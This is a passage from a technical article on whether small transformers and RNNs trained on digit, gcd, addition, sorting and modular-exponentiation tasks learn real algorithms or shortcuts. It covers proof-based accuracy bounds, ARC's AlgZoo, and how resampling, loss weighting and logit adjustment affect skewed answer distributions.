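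Neither continuation is correct, because the training task doesn't define what should follow two different blocks. This test therefore shows which rule a model uses, while the doubled letters show an error. Such differences between equally successful models may be common. Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* and found that networks that performed equally well on a task could solve it in very different ways internally.

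### What a perfect score establishes

If a model makes no errors on $n$ random inputs, its error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 10,000 random lists in the digit task therefore implies an error rate below about 0.03%. The model could still be wrong on about 30 of the 100,000 possible lists, including almost all of the 32 that contain only 0s and 1s.

More tests lower this limit, but no finite number can rule out every alternative rule on an unlimited domain. Barman and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. An operation called quus equals ordinary addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Any collection of correct sums of numbers below 57 fits both quus and addition.

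Barman and colleagues correctly conclude that a good score on any fixed set of problems, including problems outside the training range, can't by itself establish that a model has learned the rule. But Kripke's puzzle is about what makes one rule the correct interpretation of a person's past usage, and we don't have to solve it to tell a heuristic from an algorithm. It is enough to know what the model would answer on every input in the stated domain, and its weights determine that.

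If the domain is small enough, one can test a model on every input. Running a model on all 100,000 lists of five digits takes little time, and a perfect score would prove that its rule is an algorithm for those lists. It wouldn't show how the model gets its answers, since a complete lookup table would also pass. Charton's gcd task has $10^{12}$ possible pairs, so testing them all would take much more computation.

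### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

When there are too many inputs to check one by one, the structure of the model can reduce the number of cases. Gross and colleagues used this approach on their largest-number models, which take four integers from 0 to 63, giving about 16.8 million possible inputs. They proved lower bounds on the share of these inputs that each model gets right. In each proof, a program computes a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

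The longest proof runs the model on every list. It gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that these models have one attention head and no MLP. Take a list whose largest number is $m$, and a wrong answer $j$. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of the number at position $i$. Let $f_i$ be how far the logit of $j$ would exceed the logit of $m$ if that number received all the attention, including the direct contribution of the last number in the list. The model ranks $m$ above $j$ when

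$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} f_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} < 0.$$

The denominator is always positive, so only the numerator matters, and it has a separate term for each position. Suppose the model is right on the lists 8, 3, 3, 2 and 8, 5, 5, 2, so the numerator is negative for both. Ignoring small effects of position, the numerator for 8, 3, 5, 2 is the average of those two, so it is also negative. The same argument applies to every wrong answer, so the model must be right on 8, 3, 5, 2 too.

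Checking lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order, is therefore enough. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than checking every list, and proves that the average accuracy is at least 95.3%. This bound is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever the model fails on one of the corresponding simpler lists, even if it gets the original right.

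Even shorter proofs use the fact that larger numbers receive more attention. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst effect that any of them could have. This cuts the work to about $2^{21}$ operations but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%. Always answering 63 would score 6.1%, so even this loose bound shows that the model isn't making a constant guess.

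The guarantee depends on how well the explanation matches the model. A proof may need to bound the sum of two quantities that both depend on the same number in the list. Using the worst value of each quantity separately is safe but pessimistic, because those values may require the shared number to be two different things. When one quantity depends mainly on the shared number, the proof can first move that quantity's average into the other quantity, so that only a small remainder needs a separate worst-case bound. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for roughly the same amount of computation.

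Gross and colleagues found something similar when they compared models. Some of their proofs approximate the QK table by its single strongest pattern. For the same type of proof, the guarantee tended to be higher in models whose table was closer to that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats these proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a high guarantee with a short proof. This test is stricter than ordinary ablation because the proof gives the unexplained parts of the model the values that would do the most damage, while ablation replaces them with averages.

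A high accuracy guarantee on natural inputs does not rule out failure on rare answers. Lists with no number above 28 make up 4.2% of the total but account for 29 of the 64 possible answers. A model could fail on all of these lists and still meet a guarantee of 95.3%. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends easily to other input distributions, so one could prove a separate bound for each correct answer.

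The method is harder to apply to larger models. Even in the one-layer model, replacing the embedding, query and key matrices with separate approximations made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. The individual errors were small, but the proof had to cover the case where they combined in the worst possible way. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to scaling the method.

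### A 432-parameter model that resists explanation

One way to avoid worst-case errors is to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights without proving a bound. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes this approach in *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026. ARC counts an explanation of a model as complete only if it leads to an accurate estimate of the model's performance from the structure of its weights rather than from test examples.

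ARC's researchers analysed three of the recurrent networks that locate the second-largest number. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. The researchers checked each of the few linear pieces that make up its output and found that the model errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. They calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would need tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

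The next model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand it. The third model has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate, but they could not fully explain it.

The researchers explained parts of the network. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one recent number left out, which gives the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy with 22 neurons instead of 16.

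The researchers' design works, but it doesn't fully explain the trained model. Most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match most of its neurons to those in their own network. They also could not account for the errors in their approximations, which grow as the features become more complex. They therefore can't explain why the model is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

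Ordinary testing is a demanding standard for such estimates, because running this model on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough for an estimate to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for wide networks with random weights, but an estimate for a trained network also has to account for the structure that training gives the weights. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described the target as surprisingly difficult for models with only dozens to hundreds of parameters.

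A researcher who took up ARC's challenge tested the 432-parameter model with every number except the two largest set to zero, and its accuracy rose to 100%. The smaller numbers don't affect which number is second-largest, so removing them would not have improved the accuracy of a model that had learned the true rule. The test shows that this model had not learned the rule, even without a full explanation of how the model works.

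## Changing the mix of answers in training

If skewed labels cause a heuristic, models trained on a different mix of answers should be less likely to learn it. Retraining can therefore test the cause, and it may also be a remedy. One test is to make another answer the most common in training and see whether the model's default answer changes to match. Judging the remedy requires separately measuring whether the model gets more inputs right.

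Making all greatest common divisors (gcds) equally frequent in training destabilised the default answers of Charton's base-10 model, but only raised the number of gcds it predicted correctly from 13 to 17. A more even mix can also make learning harder, as it did for two-layer models on sum parity.

### Resampling, loss weighting and logit adjustment

Let $p(y)$ be the label prior and $\pi(y)$ the mix one wants instead. For $K$ equally common answers, $\pi(y)=1/K$. Resampling first draws an answer from $\pi$ and then draws an input from the natural inputs with that answer. The training distribution becomes

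$$P'(x,y)=\pi(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Loss weighting keeps the natural examples and multiplies the loss on each one by $w(y)=\pi(y)/p(y)$, which is proportional to $1/p(y)$ if all answers should count equally. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe both methods as uses of the same identity:

$$\mathbb E_{p}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\ell(x,y)\right].$$

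Weighting and resampling give the same average loss, but their individual updates can be very different. In the task of finding the largest of five digits, weighting gives the answer 0 a weight of 10,000 and the answer 9 a weight of 0.24. The list of five zeros appears only once in about 390 batches of 256, and it then has over 40 times as much weight as the rest of the batch combined. Resampling would put about 26 copies of it in every batch. Adam limits the step that one huge gradient can cause, so the two methods would probably not produce the same model.

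Logit adjustment changes neither the examples nor their weights. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, describe two versions. The first subtracts $\ln p(y)$ from each logit of a trained model, as in the earlier check for an overridden answer. The second builds the prior into the training loss,

$$-\ln\frac{p(y)\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k p(k)\,e^{z_k}},$$

and leaves it out when the model is used. If all the logits $z_k$ start out equal, the adjusted prediction already matches the prior. The loss on the digit task then starts at 1.50 nats instead of 2.30, and the first updates have no error in the answer frequencies to correct.

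| Method | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | How often each answer appears | The mix of inputs for each answer |
| Loss weighting | How much each example counts | How often each example appears |
| Logit adjustment after training | The model's final answer | The trained weights |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | Whether the logits have to include the prior | The examples and their weights |

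Adjustment after training relies on two assumptions. The first is that the model's probabilities are accurate for the training distribution, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out. The preference the model has learned may differ from the label counts, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the prior from the model's own predictions. The second, examined in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), is that inputs with a given answer have the same distribution in training and testing. When the same program generates the training and test digit lists, this second assumption holds exactly, so inaccurate probabilities are the greater concern here.

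None of these methods directly supplies a missing feature. If a model can't distinguish the inputs in group $c$, equal weighting of the answers changes its best prediction for the group to

$$q_c(y)\propto\frac{P(y\mid c)}{p(y)}\propto P(c\mid y).$$

For the base-10 gcd model, loss weighting produces the same tie between 1, 3, 7 and 9 as subtracting the log prior. It should therefore make the default answer unstable, as training on uniformly distributed gcds did, unless the new weights also lead the model to learn another divisibility test.

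### When loss weights stop mattering

The effect of loss weights can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with relative weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the networks' predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relationship to the share of images classified as dogs. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

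A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to trade accuracy on one class for accuracy on another. It can keep lowering the loss on both by making its predictions more confident. For linear classifiers, earlier theory shows that the final boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended this theory to deep networks. In the experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored some of the effect of weighting the examples.

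This suggests that loss weighting in small transformers should have its clearest lasting effect on inputs the model can't separate. It should matter less once the model has learned the function or memorised a fixed training set. A model that receives new examples at every step can't rely on memorisation, so its loss weights may matter for longer.

### Balancing answers also changes the inputs

In a task with one correct answer per input, resampling can't change the label prior without changing how often some inputs occur. The digit task is an extreme case. When all ten answers are equally common, the single list 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 makes up 10% of the training examples. The 31 lists whose largest digit is 1 make up another 10%, and so do the 40,951 lists containing a 9.

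| Property of the training examples | Natural mix | Equally common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits that are 0 | 10% | 27.4% |
| Digits that are 9 | 10% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy of the best constant guess | 41.0% | 10% |
| Accuracy of copying the last digit | 25.3% | 38.2% |
| Accuracy of taking the largest of the first four | 84.7% | 89.2% |

Balancing the answers removes the advantage of always answering 9, but it makes two other shortcuts more accurate, because lists with small answers contain more repeats. The same effect occurs on the stratified test set. A model that has learned the first-four rule would therefore be trained on fewer examples that contradict it.

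Balancing the answers also changes how much learning each feature lowers the loss. Under the natural mix, detecting a 9 in any position lowers it by 0.68 nats, while recognising the list of five zeros lowers it by about 0.0001. With balanced answers, each lowers it by 0.33 nats.

Balancing the answers would still be a good test of whether rare answers explain the small gaps between the attention scores of small digits. Lists with one 1 and four 0s would rise from 0.005% of the examples to 1.6%, so the gap between 1 and 0 should grow. Lists with one 9 and four 8s would become about four times rarer, so the gap between 9 and 8 might shrink.

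A compromise is to sample answers in proportion to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. The list of five zeros would then make up 0.13% of examples, and 27% would have the answer 9. Charton's log-uniform distribution of gcds makes the same compromise, since $1/k$ is the square root of $1/k^2$. Logit adjustment in the loss is a cleaner way to test the effect of having to learn the prior, because it doesn't change the distribution of inputs.

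### Modular exponentiation

The same difficulty arises in interpreting *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025), which compares balancing the answers with changing the sizes of the inputs. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg trained four-layer transformers to calculate the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by $c$, with $a$ and $b$ up to a million and $c$ up to 100. The models read and wrote numbers in base 1000.

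Africa and colleagues sampled $a$ and $b$ either uniformly or log-uniformly, which makes small numbers much more common. For each choice, they either kept the natural frequencies of the answers or selected examples so that the answers were uniform. The table shows accuracy after 2,500 epochs on a test set with uniform operands and answers.

| Training operands | Natural answer mix | Uniform answers |
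|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.2% | 28.1% |
| Log-uniform | 80.4% | 79.2% |

Balancing the answers helped when the operands were uniform, but much less than making small operands common. It didn't help when the operands were already log-uniform. The difference between 80.4% and 79.2% is too small to interpret, since Africa and colleagues used one random seed. The 28.1% model's training examples came from the same distribution as the test set, so matching that distribution was much less useful than training on smaller numbers.

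Log-uniform operands are unlikely to have helped mainly by correcting the imbalance in the answers, although Africa and colleagues suggest this explanation. A remainder must be smaller than $c$, and $c$ is uniform from 1 to 100 with either choice of operands. Even if all remainders were equally likely for each $c$, answers of 90 or more would make up only about 0.6% of examples. Log-uniform operands also add many trivial questions. In 12.6% of examples with these operands, $a$ is 0 or 1 or $b$ is 0, so the answer must be 0 or 1. The natural distribution of answers therefore remains heavily skewed towards small numbers.

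Small operands could help in at least two other ways. $a$ and $b$ each fit into a single base-1000 token in a quarter of log-uniform examples, compared with about one in a million uniform examples. Small operands also make questions repeat more often, and repetition helped models learn in Charton and Kempe's experiments. In Charton's gcd experiments, log-uniform operands greatly improved the base-10 model without changing the distribution of gcds, which supports an explanation based on operands.

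The order of learning also suggests that answer frequency wasn't the main obstacle. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy rose from 20% to 100% for $c=23$, 46, 69 and 92. Africa and colleagues saw similar jumps for other related values of $c$, but not when they grouped the results by answer. A more direct test would be to resample log-uniform examples to match the answer frequencies of the uniform-operand data. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the gain would not depend on a more balanced set of answers.

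The models had default answers during training. Africa and colleagues examined a log-uniform model at 30% accuracy on naturally distributed answers. It answered 19 on all 10,012 examples whose correct answer was 91, but these included only 512 different questions. When the researchers removed duplicates and generated more examples, 1 became the most frequent wrong answer. The model still answered 19 on common inputs, but it answered 1 on rarer ones.

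These results suggest that 1 was a fallback for rare or unfamiliar inputs. The label prior could explain the choice of 1, since the answer is 1 when $b=0$ or $a=1$, as long as $c$ is larger than 1. The prior doesn't explain 19 as easily. An answer of 19 may depend on a feature shared by common inputs, and comparing how often 19 occurs among inputs with that feature to how often it occurs overall would help test this.

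### Skewed votes and tied votes

Changing a dataset can introduce another problem that looks like an effect of skewed labels. In an informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026, a researcher trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether a list of bits contained more 1s than 0s. Lists of even length can be tied, and the researcher labelled ties 0.

| Training lists | Share of ties | Split between the two labels | Accuracy |
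|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | 50/50 | 95.5% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | about 61/39 | 70.9% |
| Even length, no ties | 0% | 50/50 | 95.8% |
| Even length, no ties | 0% | 35/65 | 95.8% |
| Even length, added ties | 30% | 50/50 | 54.5% |

Ties reduced accuracy to near chance even with balanced labels, and a 35/65 label split without ties did no harm. Comparing only the first two rows would make skewed labels look harmful, because adding ties also skewed the labels.

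The researcher attributes the failure to giving undefined inputs an arbitrary label. However, labeling ties 0 is correct if the task is to detect a strict majority of 1s. The model may instead learn from ties a threshold that works only for short lists. With 12 bits, for example, answering 1 when more than 54% of the bits are 1s is always correct. On random lists of 301 bits, a length the researcher used in another test, the same threshold would be wrong about 43% of the time. If the models in this comparison were also tested on long lists, such a threshold could account for much of their loss of accuracy.

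The experiment is a useful control for mild skew but provides little evidence about severe skew. In the 35/65 condition, one label was less than twice as common as the other, whereas in the digit task, the answer 9 is about 41,000 times as common as 0.

### Rare carries in addition

Balancing can also target rare kinds of calculation instead of rare answers. One example is a sum in which a carry passes through several columns. In $555+446$, the units produce a carry, and the other two columns each add up to 9, so the carry passes through both and makes the answer 1001. Each extra column that has to add up to 9 makes such a sum ten times rarer.

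In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained six-layer models on three-digit addition. They balanced the training data by number of carries, with about 2,500 examples each for zero, one, two and three, and included more short numbers. These changes improved accuracy compared with random sampling, but models trained on 10,000 balanced examples still levelled off at slightly over 85% when they wrote the answer in the usual order. When they wrote the units digit first, they learned addition almost perfectly from a few thousand examples. This order makes the function easier to learn because each output digit depends only on two input digits and a carry.

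Extra examples can't remove every failure if the model is too limited. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition and included extra examples of cascading carries in the training data. The model could pass a carry through one column but failed on longer cascades. They suggested that the model's limited capacity went to the more common cases.

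The follow-up paper *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) shows that depth was crucial. Making difficult carries more frequent in training helped the one-layer model train faster but did not lower its final loss. Adding heads to the single layer didn't help either. The one-layer model made 12,621 errors on a million test questions, while two-layer models with three heads per layer made none.

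The one-layer error rate is close to what one would expect from a failure on long cascades. In random five-digit addition, a column produces a carry by itself 45% of the time and adds up to 9 in 10% of cases. A carry can begin in any of three columns and then pass through at least two more, giving

$$3\times0.45\times0.1^2=1.35\%.$$

If the test questions were random, this would account for nearly all of the model's 1.26% error rate.

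The accurate models work out carries by classifying each column as certain to carry, certain not to carry, or undecided because its digits add up to 9. An undecided column carries only if the column to its right does. Quirke and colleagues found the parts needed for this method in all 27 of their accurate addition and mixed addition-subtraction models. In four of them, they also changed internal activations to confirm how the carry affected the answer.

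The researchers' successful models used enriched data as well as extra layers. In 60% of the training examples, the researchers made known difficult cases more common, for instance by changing digits so that selected columns added up to 9. The longest cascades naturally occur in only about three in 10,000 ten-digit questions. The researchers also added subtractions of a number from itself, after an early model answered −000000 instead of +000000. This raised the frequency of such questions from 0.0001% to 0.6% for six-digit numbers.

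Enrichment isn't always necessary with two layers. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained models on a random 30% of all sums below 1,000. All six two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, while the one-layer models did not. Consecutive carries make up about 4% of these sums, which makes them much more common than the longest cascades in ten-digit addition. A model trained on three-digit sums would otherwise struggle with six-digit ones, but Kruthoff found that adding a tiny number of longer examples to the training set helped the learned method generalise to them.

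### Harder lists for sorting

Sorting models have a similar problem with rare repetitions. In a 2023 bootcamp project, Qi and Zhong trained one-layer attention-only transformers to sort lists of ten digits. Models trained on uniformly random lists did poorly on lists such as 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which require switching from one digit to the other at the right position. Only about one random list in 217,000 contains exactly two different digits.

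Qi and Zhong created more of these lists by choosing a set of allowed digits, either at random or as a run of neighbouring digits, and then drawing the list from that set. The resulting model correctly sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of the harder ones. Many of its remaining errors were of the original kind, such as writing seven 8s and three 9s for a list with six 8s and four 9s.

A major cause of the errors was how the model used its earlier outputs. The sorting models of Urdshals and Urdshals looked for the smallest number larger than the last one written. This shortcut can fail when numbers repeat, because the next number may be the same as the last one. Training on more examples with repeats had reduced the errors, but when Qi and Zhong prevented the attention queries from using the previously written number, the model reached 100% test accuracy. They suggest that the shortcut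 had kept the original model from fully learning a better method, which calculates each position in the sorted list directly.
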